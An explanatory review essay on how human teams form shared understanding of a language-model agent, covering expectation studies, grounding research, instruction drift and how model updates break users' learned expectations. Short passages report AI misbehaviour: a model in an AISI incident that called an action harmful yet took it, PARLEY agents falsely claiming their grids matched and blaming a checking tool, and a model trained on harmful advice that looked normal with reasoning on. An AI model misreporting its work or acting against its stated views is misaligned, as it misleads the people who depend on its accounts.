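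Everyone then worked with their model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and make up funny phrases from sets of initials. Afterwards, those who had read an inflated description lowered their ratings and those who had read a deflated one raised theirs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Morabito and colleagues don't report the size of the remaining gap in their main text, or a significance test for it.

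It is surprising that any gap remained in the same direction. Inflated expectations came from a page describing a stronger model in the same family, so most people who had them were using the weakest models, while most people with deflated expectations were using the strongest. If their ratings had come to match the models, the people with deflated expectations would have given the higher ratings by the end. But the design limits what the study shows about agreement. Only the two mid-ranked models had some users with inflated expectations and others with deflated ones, so the comparison between opposite expectations of the same model is based on just 36 people.

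People produced better work with stronger models (a standardized coefficient of 0.44), but the descriptions had no detectable effect on quality (0.14). Quality didn't predict changes in people's impressions of the model's usefulness (−0.01) or intelligence (0.11). Whether the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and how much their confidence about working with it had grown (0.47 and 0.36) were both good predictors. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, so the real link between quality and impressions may be stronger than measured.

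If Ruth expects a brilliant assistant and Piet expects a poor one, an adequate draft will disappoint her and please him. Their ratings of the assistant will move closer together, although neither has learned which reports the assistant misreads.

Their expectations may also lead them to work differently. On the task with the initials, people with inflated expectations sent more and shorter messages than people with deflated expectations, and the phrases they submitted were about twice as close to the model's wording. This task was the most open-ended and always came last, so the researchers can't tell whether the difference appeared because of the kind of task or the time spent with the model. The study lasted a single session, so the gap in ratings might still close after months of use. Even then, two people who both give a model 4 out of 5 might expect different mistakes from it.

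### Talking about the model

Discussion can remove disagreement without removing much error. Suppose the agent reads 30% of reports with restated figures correctly. Ruth thinks the rate is 50%, while Halim and Piet both think it is 80%. If *p* is the true rate, *b*ᵢ is each person's belief, *b̄* is the average belief and *n* is the number of people, then

(1/*n*) Σ(*b*ᵢ − *p*)² = (*b̄* − *p*)² + (1/*n*) Σ(*b*ᵢ − *b̄*)².

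The left side, the team's average squared error, is 0.18 here. The right side splits this into 0.16 from the error of their average belief and 0.02 from their disagreement. If the three compromise on 70%, their similarity score would be perfect, but their squared error is still 0.16, and Ruth, who was closest to the truth, is now further from it. If she instead shows the others some misread footnotes and they adopt her estimate, the similarity score would also be perfect, but the error falls to 0.04.

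Teams seem to think more alike when they plan together. The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes research in which planning improved shared mental models, as measured by Pathfinder's C, and more similar models helped people anticipate what information others needed. But the analysts can't settle whether the agent misreads footnotes by agreeing on an answer, as a team can with its own plan.

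People can also pick up a model's wording and use it in conversation. In the first of two experiments in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024; earlier titled *AI's Social Forcefield*), 97 people answered customer complaints using ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to suggest either warm or formal replies. When an interviewer later asked participants about the task, they used an average of 3.00 words per utterance from their own session and 2.79 from a session in the other group, a difference of about one word in every five utterances. Colleagues who use the same chatbot may therefore start to sound slightly more alike, but we can infer little from this about whether they expect the same things from it.

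In the second experiment, 20 teams with 69 members in total spent 40 minutes on a video call, working out which arrangements of gems cursed a treasure chest. They had a voice assistant that the researchers introduced as AI, though it only played recorded messages and was not a language model. Some teams heard useful hints and others heard misleading or irrelevant ones. The voice was either an actor's or robotic.

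Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, and they picked up some of its vocabulary. When they referred to key parts of the puzzle, the share of their terms that came from the assistant rose by 6 percentage points on average. It rose by 15 points when the assistant gave useful hints in a human voice, and essentially didn't change when it gave bad hints in a robotic voice. For minor details, though, the share rose by about 11 points in teams that got bad hints.

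Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how well their team agreed on strategy. Among teams with useful hints, agreement was similar with either voice. Among teams with bad hints, it was lower with the human voice and higher with the robotic one. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people found it easier to treat a robotic-sounding assistant as an outsider, and that this united them.

This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Each condition had only five teams, and the analysis treats the 69 people as independent although they worked in teams. The statistics are also inconsistent, because an F of 5.5 with those sample sizes implies a p-value of about 0.002, not the reported 0.041.

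The questionnaire relies on people to report whether they agree instead of comparing their beliefs, and they may be poor judges of this. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* compared all-human, mixed and all-AI teams in an emergency response simulation and found that people's sense of their team's shared understanding did not predict how well the team performed.

### What team experiments have compared

A few experiments with artificial teammates have directly measured how similar teammates' mental models are. Schelble and colleagues compared teams of three people with teams of two people and one agent, and teams of one person and two agents. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* reports that the teams with agents needed clear communication about goals and discussion focused on actions, and that the similarity of their mental models was less consistent than in all-human teams. The researchers could not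 evaluate the agents' mental models, which limited what they could conclude about the team as a whole.

*I See You* used the same three kinds of team and varied how much spatial information they had. With more information, similarity tended to go up in teams with agents and down in all-human teams. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant, but separate tests of each trend were inconclusive, so it isn't clear which kind of team changed. In written answers, participants indicated that more spatial information made the agent easier to understand.

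These experiments scored how similarly team members understood the team and its work, rather than whether two people expected the same behaviour from an agent. A team of one person and two agents has no second person whose expectations could be compared.

No published study appears to have measured whether human teammates agree about a language model they all use. Researchers who study teams have compared teammates' views of their task, while those who study language models have mostly questioned people who don't work together.

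### A study that would measure agreement

Researchers already have much of the method for measuring whether teammates hold the same picture of a model. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), people played a surveillance game with an AI agent and took a quiz about what it would do in specific situations, such as whether it would make a detour to identify something nearby. Before the game, one group read a document describing the agent, another practised with it, and a control group did neither. The quiz measures how accurately each person predicts the agent's behaviour. If people who work together took it separately, researchers could also measure how similar their answers are.

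A suitable experiment might recruit 120 teams of three and have them use one fixed version of a language model for several weeks. The researchers would independently vary three things: whether teammates read the same description of the model, whether they see one another's results, and whether they can discuss it. This gives eight conditions of 15 teams each. Some descriptions would have to be wrong, so that the researchers could tell whether teammates had agreed on the truth or only on what they had read.

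Each week, participants would work alone to estimate the chance that the model gets each of 40 new cases right. For a few other cases, they would predict which files it will open or change. The researchers would run every case many times to find the true rates. They could then calculate similarity and accuracy from the same answers, and see whether discussion had improved both or only produced more pairs like Ann and Ben.

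The researchers would also need to compare agreement between teammates with agreement between people from different teams in the same condition, since strangers who generalize in the same way will agree to some extent. If teammates agreed no more than strangers did, working together would not have made their pictures of the model more alike. Participants could also predict one another's answers, which would show whether teammates who disagreed knew that they did. They could also name the person they would ask about a difficult case, which would show whether they knew whom to turn to.

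The study has to be this large because its ability to detect a difference depends more on the number of teams than on the number of people. With 60 teams on each side of a comparison, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. Riedl and colleagues had only ten on each side when they compared human and robotic voices, so the difference would have to be about 1.3 standard deviations for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

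### When one person knows the model best

Disagreement among teammates about the model may not matter much, as long as they know whom to ask. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) predicts that the knowledge needed for long projects with AI will be spread across people, agents, documents and tools. A team could therefore have one member learn what errors the agent makes and have the others consult that person.

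Different mental models can also help a team catch mistakes. Suppose Ruth and Halim both review the agent's drafts, and each notices 60% of its errors. If they notice the same errors, they catch 60% between them. If what one notices is unrelated to what the other notices, only 16% of the errors (40% of 40%) get past both, so they catch 84%.

But Ruth can only help with the cases that reach her. If Halim has never heard that restated figures cause trouble, he has no reason to show her a report that contains them, and the agent's confident draft won't make him suspicious. He only needs to know that reports with restated figures go to Ruth, not everything she knows. Piet needs to know this too, because if he assumes she checks every report when she checks only the ones people bring her, a misread figure can get past all three of them.

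*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* lists what everyone needs to agree on: what to delegate to an AI system, what to review, how to verify it and who should verify it. This is far less than a full account of the model's errors, but it has to be accurate as well as shared. If the analysts agree to check only the long reports, they will all miss short ones with restated figures.

The agent makes it harder to keep track of who knows what, because people can ask it questions too. Larson (2021) studied how people adjust their sense of who knows what when an AI agent joins their team. If Piet asks the agent about bankruptcy law and Ruth thinks nobody should, they disagree about where the team's expertise lies, and a team that divides up its knowledge needs to agree on that. Depending on one person is also risky. If Ruth is wrong about the agent, everyone who defers to her is wrong too, and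 if she leaves, the team loses most of what it knew about the agent.

The case for complementary knowledge is therefore strong for the details of a model's errors, but weak for which cases need checking and who checks them. Researchers should score these separately. With a single similarity score, a team would lose points for dividing up the details sensibly, and a disagreement about who should check the footnotes might go unnoticed.

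## Whether the model can keep its side of a shared understanding

The three analysts can agree on who checks the footnotes even if the agent represents nothing about them. In the other sense of "shared", Ruth and the agent need compatible understandings of the work, which depends on the agent as well as Ruth.

### What the agent would have to track

Suppose Ruth asks for a draft assessment for Piet. A human junior would know that Piet has to set a limit by Friday, that Halim has already checked the cash flow, and that nobody has told Piet about the customer's new lawsuit. He would leave out the cash flow check and put the lawsuit in the first paragraph. An agent with no record of each person's goals, role and knowledge could write an accurate draft that repeats Halim's work and doesn't mention the lawsuit until page nine.

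*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* argues that awareness has to work across the whole team. It says that research on explaining AI systems is often one-sided, because the person learns about the system while the system keeps no model of the person.

The same paper uses "understanding", when applied to an agent, to mean only the representations the agent maintains and the actions it produces. It therefore distinguishes human mental models, machine representations and observable compatibility of action. One could reply that a team needs only observably compatible actions. For example, if the agent has standing instructions from Ruth to put legal disputes at the top of every draft, Piet will see the lawsuit even though the agent has no record of what he knows.

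This reply works as long as the team's circumstances stay the same. If Halim takes over Piet's job for a week and already knows about the lawsuit but not about the deadline, the standing instructions produce the same draft as before. An agent that tracked who knew what would write a different one. Researchers can test for this tracking by varying what each reader has been told and checking whether the draft changes accordingly, without having to settle what the agent "really" understands.

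### Inferring what teammates believe

In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) tested whether a language model can track people's beliefs by giving it six recorded conversations from a team search task and asking what each team member thought. In the task, a "searcher" walked through a building looking for coloured boxes while a "director" guided her by voice, using a map that was partly wrong.

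Three models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and a small Gemma model) read the transcripts. After each of the 1,142 utterances, they filled in nine fields covering what each person believed, what each thought the other believed, their goals and commitments, and any belief the two shared. Two students did the same, then repeated the work with video of what the searcher saw. Their second set of answers became the reference.

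A language model compared every set of answers with the reference and counted four kinds of discrepancy. A contradiction or a false belief conflicts with the reference, an omission leaves out something the reference includes, and an unsupported belief adds something the reference neither confirms nor rules out. The score for one conversation is

*s* = (*w*₁*B* + *w*₂*F* + *w*₃*U* + *w*₄*O*) / *N*,

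where *B*, *F*, *U* and *O* count contradictions, false beliefs, unsupported beliefs and omissions, and *N* is the number of utterances. The weights would let a team treat some errors as worse than others, but Kowalyshyn and Scheutz set them all to 1. They then rescaled the scores so that the best result in the study became 1 and the worst became 0. A perfect-looking 1.0 for o3-mini on the second conversation therefore still represents 120 discrepancies in 147 utterances.

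The table shows the total discrepancies across all six conversations, except in its last column. That column covers only the first conversation, where the researchers checked the judging model's decisions by hand.

| Who read the transcript | Conflicts with reference | Omissions | Unsupported beliefs | Discrepancies per utterance | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 199 | 394 | 645 | 1.1 | 155 of 177 |
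| Gemma | 818 | 1 | 446 | 1.1 | 147 of 186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 956 | 930 | 1,510 | 3.0 | 383 of 528 |
| Students | 961 | 383 | 233 | 1.4 | 98 of 187 |

The students did better than all three models when only confirmed errors were counted, although two of the models did better on the raw counts. Each model judged its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the students'. When the researchers checked the first conversation, nearly half of the errors Claude had marked in the students' answers were not errors. Gemma found only one omission in its own answers, but it may have been poor at noticing omissions.

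The models tended to fail on directions and disfluent speech. When the director said "uh" while describing a cubicle and a door, o3-mini attributed a new goal to him that isn't in the reference. o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both had their highest rates of unsupported beliefs in the second-shortest conversation, although Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggest that such beliefs build up over long ones.

The students' errors show that some of what teammates believe can't be inferred from their words. Similarly, an agent at the insurance firm may have every email about a customer but lack what Piet learned by phone.

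These models are also old by now, and a newer dataset covers more recent ones. *Humans' ALMANAC* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) records 25 pairs of people working together over text chat. The Guide had a map with a route on it, and the Follower had to draw that route. Participants briefly described their thinking at three points during the task. Afterwards they labelled each of their own actions, 2,987 in total, with how clear the team's goal was, what they thought their partner intended, and what they were doing, such as carrying out an agreed plan or repairing a mistake. Having people report their own beliefs avoids relying on an outsider's guess, though they may have tidied up their reasons in hindsight.

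The researchers then asked six models to predict the next label from the conversation so far and the person's earlier labels. In sessions where the Guide could see the drawing, GPT-5.5 predicted Followers' labels correctly 72% of the time for the team's goal, 75% for the partner's intent and 60% for the person's own reasoning. For Guides, the figures were 41%, 37% and 29%. Always choosing the most common label would have been right roughly 57%, 71% and 47% of the time across both roles, so GPT-5.5 may have done worse than that on Guides. A Guide plans the route and watches the Follower's progress, and much of that never appears in the chat.

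The dataset also gives the deflationary reply some support. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 what a Follower was thinking, its accuracy at predicting the type of the Follower's next action rose by only about two percentage points. But the labels for the Follower's thinking are coarse, and a fuller account might help more.

If models could track beliefs reliably, a team could use one to warn members when their understandings were diverging. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tested the detection step on 20 pairs who had to find and photograph targets in a video game. A model found 1,447 discrepancies between partners, mostly omissions. That is about one every 27 seconds of play, so a system that reported each one would interrupt far too often.

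A pair's average discrepancy count over the first three levels correlated at 0.56 with its count on the fourth. As the researchers acknowledge, this could simply mean that some pairs always have more discrepancies than others. They compared the detector's counts with performance in only two teams, which is too few to show that the two are related.

### Asking, acknowledging and repairing

People usually ask what a colleague believes rather than relying on inference alone. Linguists call the steps people take to establish mutual understanding "grounding acts". *Conversational Grounding* (2024) describes a widely used list by David Traum, which includes acknowledging what someone has said, repairing an earlier statement, and requesting a repair. If Ruth says "use last year's figures", Halim might ask whether she means the original or the restated ones (a request for repair), Ruth might say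 "restated" (a repair), and Halim might say "got it" (an acknowledgement).

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took records of emotional support, language teaching and attempts at persuasion, removed the expert's turns one at a time, and had GPT-3.5 write replacements. On average, the model's turns were 77.5% less likely than the experts' to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, experts asked a follow-up question in 28% of turns and the model in 11%. In the teaching conversations, both asked them about equally often.

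In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analyzed logs of people's conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and models did so in 2% of theirs. Users followed up on earlier turns about 16 times as often as models did.

The clarification gap is weaker evidence against models than it seems, because it compares models with users rather than with human assistants. In a third set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, the assistant also clarified in only 2% of turns. More worryingly, users had to restate or correct what they wanted in about 23% of turns with a model, compared with 7% with a human assistant. This comparison is also rough, since the tasks differed.

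Models often acknowledged messages, for instance by repeating part of a request before carrying it out. The 2023 study had found too few acknowledgements, but it counted only turns that did nothing but acknowledge. In ALMANAC, people who acknowledged a message tended to report that they and their partner were aligned. A reply like "I see" is therefore some evidence that a person has understood, but much weaker evidence that a model has.

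Models can ask users questions when something prompts them to. Shaikh and Mozannar's group built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 real requests, only some of which call for a question. Models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. They nearly always responded correctly when no question was needed, but only about 2% of the time when one was. A small Llama model scored 54% after the researchers added a program that predicted when a question was needed and instructed the model to ask one. At least part of the problem was therefore the models' learned default behavior.

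Measurements from 2026 are harder to compare because they focus more on results than on counts of grounding acts. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people solve picture puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner could see the target pattern and the other had the pieces. Pairs made more mistakes when they couldn't both see the work in progress, but they used about the same number of words, whereas human pairs usually talk more to make up for the lack of a shared view. The pairs also didn't improve over four puzzles, even though the same pieces kept coming back and human partners develop a shorthand when that happens. With ten people in each combination of role and view, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

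### Feeling understood

Liang and Banks (2025), in *On the Same Page*, asked 162 ChatGPT users to paste in part of a conversation that had gone well or badly, then say how they thought their understanding of the situation matched the AI's and how it differed. Their answers fell into eight themes.

Five of the themes could count for or against shared understanding:

- whether the AI grasped the user's words and intentions
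- whether it worked towards the same goal in a similar way
- whether the exchange flowed
- whether it took account of context
- whether the user was satisfied with the result

People mentioned the other three only when describing differences: a lack of human-like abilities, technical limits, and suspicion of the answers. One participant complained that "GPT won't ask."

Liang and Banks studied what people perceive and did not compare those perceptions with what the AI did. Satisfaction with the result is one of the study's themes, so it would also be circular to say that perceived shared understanding leads to satisfying results. Piet might say the agent understood him because the draft looked right, then find out in March that it had the wrong figure.

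Assistants now ask more questions before they answer, which should improve their answers. Asking questions also seems to make people feel understood when the answer is wrong. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 180 people in which an assistant recommended products and plans, either straight away or after two questions about the user's preferences. The researchers built the answers from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, and two of every three answers broke a requirement that the user could see. In one case, the user needed a smart lock within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock that suited their answer but took two weeks to arrive.

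People who had answered questions felt better understood and spent less time reading the answer they received, 55 seconds on average compared with 81 in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%). Some of this is reasonable, because the answers they received matched their preferences, while the other group got preferences chosen at random.

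A second comparison is less open to other explanations. Among people who had answered questions, 37% pointed out the mistake when it was in a part of the plan the assistant had not asked about, but only 23% did when it was in a part the assistant had asked about. They seem to have taken a question about one aspect of the installation as a sign that the assistant had dealt with the rest of it. If the agent asks Ruth which currency to use for the debt, she would be wise to check the debt figure as carefully as before.

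### When the written record falls behind

Even if Ruth and the agent start with compatible pictures of the work, those pictures can diverge. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* uses the term "coordination continuity" for the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. It describes a four-stage cycle in which people and agents build enough common understanding to proceed, act on it, drift apart as circumstances change, and rebuild it.

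Drift is a particular problem with agents because they work from written goals, plans and instructions, which stay the same until somebody edits them. Suppose the analysts decide over lunch to stop offering cover above €200,000 in one country. If nobody updates the instruction file, the agent will keep recommending higher limits there and citing the firm's old policy in its drafts.

One of the paper's cases is a small scientific team that analysed biological data with agents between March and June 2026. The team kept its notes, definitions and specifications in a shared store that both people and agents could read. Before an analysis, an agent asked the team questions one at a time, and the answers went into a specification for the agent to follow. Once, three people gave three different answers to the same question and had not realized that they disagreed. The questions were therefore useful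 to the team regardless of what the agent did with the answers.

But much of the discussion took place around the screen and was never written into the specification. When one member handed agent-written code to another, the code showed what it did but often not why the team wanted it that way. The agent had the team's decisions but not the reasons for them, so it could not detect when a decision no longer applied.

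Giving the agent more to read may not solve this. The paper cites an evaluation by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that files of background context made agents more expensive to run but didn't generally make them more successful. The paper recommends checking whether a goal or plan is still current at "consequential moments", when an agent is about to act on something uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. The insurance team would check when a limit goes out to a customer, rather than each time the agent opens a file.

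Nobody has yet tested this framework. It draws on two small studies and the researchers' experience in their own workplace, and it is flexible enough that almost any failure after a change of plan could count as drift. A fair test would compare how often agents act on outdated instructions in teams that check their instructions at important moments and in teams that work as usual.

### Taking the agent's word for it

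Ruth could also ask the agent how it behaves. If it replies that it always flags restated figures, she might plan her work around that, as she would with a colleague. Earlier studies found that models' explanations of single answers do little to help people predict the models' other answers. A general statement about the agent's behavior covers far more cases than an explanation of one answer, so it could do more damage if it is wrong.

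The UK AI Security Institute gives a serious example in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). When the institute asked a model separately about a certain action, the model often called it harmful, yet it took that action during the task. This was one model in one scenario, so it doesn't tell us how often models act against their stated views. Still, a teammate who relied on that answer would have wrongly expected the model not to take the action.

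People don't always do what they say they will either, but a human colleague's promise usually affects his later behaviour, because he remembers making it and expects others to hold him to it. The agent may answer Ruth's question in one session and read the report in another, with no record of the first. Unless its training or instructions connect what it says to what it does later, its answer describes what a careful assistant would do, which may differ from what this agent does.

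An agent's account of the work can be as unreliable as its account of itself. *PARLEY* (2026) tested pairs of language model agents on puzzles in which each had only part of the information. In one puzzle, a checking tool reported that the agents' two grids still differed in one place, but the agents said the grids matched perfectly and blamed the tool.

Ruth can treat what the agent says about its own behavior as a prediction and test it. If it says it flags restated figures, she can run it on 50 old reports that contain them. If it flags 31, she can expect a warning about three times in five. She can also check a claim that it read the footnotes against the log of what it opened, although opening a page doesn't prove that the agent used it. No such record shows why it preferred one figure to another, so she has much less reason to rely on its explanation of that choice.

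## What a model update does to users' expectations

Ruth's test on 50 old reports applies only to the version of the agent she tested. If the vendor replaces that version, the new one may flag restated figures more or less often, and she has no reason to repeat the test unless she hears about the change. Even a more accurate version can leave her worse off if it misreads reports she has stopped checking.

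### How a more accurate version can do harm

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with one that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the system on those patients.

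The same thing could happen at the insurance firm. Say the agent's old version reads 800 of 1,000 reports correctly and the new version reads 900, but the new one misreads 60 reports that the old one got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score for an update from version h₁ to version h₂:

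C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x)).

Here A is 1 if a version's answer to case x is correct and 0 if it isn't, so the score is the share of the old version's successes that the new version repeats. In the example it is 740/800, or 0.925. This is only slightly more than the new version would have scored if its 100 mistakes had fallen on reports at random. Because it is right 90% of the time, it would still have repeated about 90% of the old successes.

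Suppose Ruth knew exactly which reports the old version misread. In every 1,000 reports, she accepted its figures for the 800 it read correctly and read the other 200 herself. If an accepted figure saves the firm €4 when it is right and costs €16 when it is wrong, she was saving €3,200. After the update she accepts figures for the same 800 reports, but 60 of those figures are now wrong. She saves €2,960 on the 740 correct ones and loses €960 on the rest, for a net saving of €2,000. A colleague who knew nothing about the agent and accepted every figure would also save €2,000, so Ruth's knowledge of the old version no longer gives her an advantage.

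An update like this can only hurt her until she changes her habits, because all 160 improvements are in reports that she reads herself anyway. The colleague who accepts everything benefits immediately, because the old version saved him nothing on balance. Compatibility therefore matters most to the people who have learned the most about a system.

### An update in the middle of a game

Bansal and colleagues tested this with the assembly-line game, in which players learn when to accept Marvin's verdicts. Each player worked through 150 objects. At the 75th, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% in one of three ways. For some players, Marvin failed on the same kind of object as before, but less often. For others, it failed on a narrower kind of object, such as small blue squares instead of blue squares, which introduced no new errors. For the rest, it made mistakes on objects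 it had previously got right.

Players whose updated Marvin made new errors earned less than players whose Marvin never changed, even though the updated Marvin was more accurate. Their earnings dropped after the update and then levelled off as they learned the new rule. Players who got a compatible update earned more than those with no update.

The payments made this result likely. A player who knew Marvin's mistakes perfectly would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%. Such a player could gain at most 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 objects, while accepting a single wrong verdict cost 16 cents. With a larger jump in accuracy or a smaller penalty, the incompatible update might have raised earnings within the game. The experiment shows that a more accurate system can make a team perform worse, but not how often real updates do this.

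### Training the new version to keep old successes

An update is fully compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. Developers usually can't track what each user trusts, so Bansal and colleagues also define a stricter, global standard that requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was. An update that meets this standard is compatible with every user's mental model.

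Few updates will meet it, so the researchers changed the training process to bring new versions closer. Developers normally train a classifier to minimize a loss L, which is high when the classifier gives a low probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L_c = L + λ_c · D.

The researchers call the term D dissonance. It equals L on cases the old version got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses the weight λ_c, which sets how heavily the loss penalizes new errors. For example, if the new version gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, L is 0.51. With a weight of 1, the total loss is 1.02 if the old version got the case right and 0.51 if it didn't, so training puts more emphasis on cases the old version got right. The researchers also tried rewarding the new version for imitating the old one's probabilities, but imitating them on every case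 teaches it the old mistakes as well.

To measure how compatible updates from ordinary training are, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, using both logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a small neural network. The second classifier always performed better, but its compatibility scores with the first were low.

| What the classifier predicts | Logistic regression | Neural network |
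|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will commit another crime | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.40 | 0.76 |

In the worst case, the second classifier got 60% of the cases the first had gotten right wrong. But a classifier trained on 200 examples probably gets some cases right by luck, and no method could be expected to preserve those successes. With the dissonance term added, the researchers could raise compatibility quite far with little loss of performance. Beyond that, further gains in compatibility came with larger losses of accuracy.

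A global score also counts cases that a particular user never sees. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) gave extra weight to each user's own past cases. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average. In a test with ten students, the trade-off improved by about 300% for one student but was slightly worse for three than with no personalization. The method also assumes that a user's future cases will resemble the past ones.

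### What carries over to language models

A credit-risk classifier gives one of two answers, which its developer can check against the outcome, whereas a language model writes a whole assessment that can be better in one paragraph and worse in the next. Neither the model's vendor nor Ruth can list in advance the reports she will give it.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea of compatibility to language models. It also counted changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to cope with the old mistake. If the agent always reports thousands as millions, Halim can correct for it, but he may not notice when the new version mixes up two currencies instead.

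For open-ended answers, they scored the quality of each version's output and counted how often the score fell. When they moved from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score for conversation summaries rose slightly, but 49% of the summaries got worse. They counted any drop, however small, so two versions of equal quality would also show a drop in about half the cases.

Their results for multiple-choice questions are easier to interpret. On a test of everyday language understanding, Llama 1 scored 72.7% and Llama 2 scored 72.9%, but 10.3% of all the questions went from right to wrong. That is 14% of the questions Llama 1 had answered correctly, which gives a compatibility score of 0.86.

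Echterhoff and colleagues then trained an add-on to reduce these losses. The training pulls the model towards the ordinary new version wherever it predicts the right next piece of text, and towards the old version wherever it predicts a wrong one. This cut the share of questions that went from right to wrong by 41%, to 6.1%. But accuracy also rose to 79.5%, so total mistakes fell by about a quarter, and part of the 41% reduction would come with any model that accurate. On the same test with two versions of Microsoft's Phi, the add-on didn't improve accuracy, and slightly more answers went from right to wrong. On school mathematics with those versions, however, answers that went from right to wrong fell by 29%, while total mistakes fell by only 5%.

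Language models' answers vary between runs, so some apparent changes between versions are only chance. To account for this, Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each version the same 2,000 exam questions ten times. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7% between two versions of the Qwen model, but the newer version was reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. These changes were often complete reversals, with accuracy on the typical question changing by 90 percentage points. The new version was better at economics, physics and psychology but worse at law. Between two Llama versions, the subject that got worse was physics.

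Cacioli found as many Qwen losses after shuffling the version labels as before, but shuffling appears to keep the size of each change and randomize only its direction. It therefore tests whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the losses are real, and a fall from nine right answers in ten to none is hard to put down to chance. The more serious limitation is that these are small models, which fail more than half the questions. A leading model of late 2026 has far fewer failures, old or new.

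It would help users to know which answers an update had broken. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates to small open models. On multiple-choice questions, the best sign was the new version's low confidence. Among questions the old version had got right, it separated broken answers from intact ones with a score of 0.82 to 0.85 (0.5 is guessing). But users don't know which questions the old version got right, and across all the questions the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

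Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old version. Among the examples they highlight, this clearly improved accuracy only once, by 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. Users also can't assume that an update will preserve the answers the old version was most confident in. The old version's confidence was a poor predictor of which correct programming answers would become wrong, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that updates to image classifiers can cause errors even on images the old version classified correctly with high confidence.

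### Changes that nobody announces

Users can prepare for an update that has a new name and a release date, but vendors also change models without renaming them. The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. GPT-4 improved on questions that require several pieces of knowledge, but it made more formatting mistakes in code and became less willing to answer sensitive questions. A user who had learned in March which of the two models to use for each task would have been wrong about some of those tasks by June.

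Later studies suggest that this still happens. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues ran ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan points out that studies like this rarely establish how small a change they could detect, or how much two runs of an unchanged model would differ.

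Vendors offer dated versions to customers who want a model to stay fixed, but one recent result raises doubts about whether these solve the problem. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate other agents. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, and eight identical runs in June showed none. The researchers conclude that OpenAI must have changed the model without saying so. That is possible, but a measurement of exactly zero in every run could also mean that something in the experiment had stopped working.

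A model can also behave differently when its settings change. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Firms often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. If the insurance firm did so, Ruth might see behaviour that was new to her from a version she thought she knew.

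### Whether people start exploring again

An update does less harm if people notice it and start learning again. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on this. It analyses about 140,000 conversations that 7,955 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, separating what people asked for in the first message of each conversation from how they asked for it. In "Please help me write a poem about rain", the poem is the request and "please help me" is part of the phrasing.

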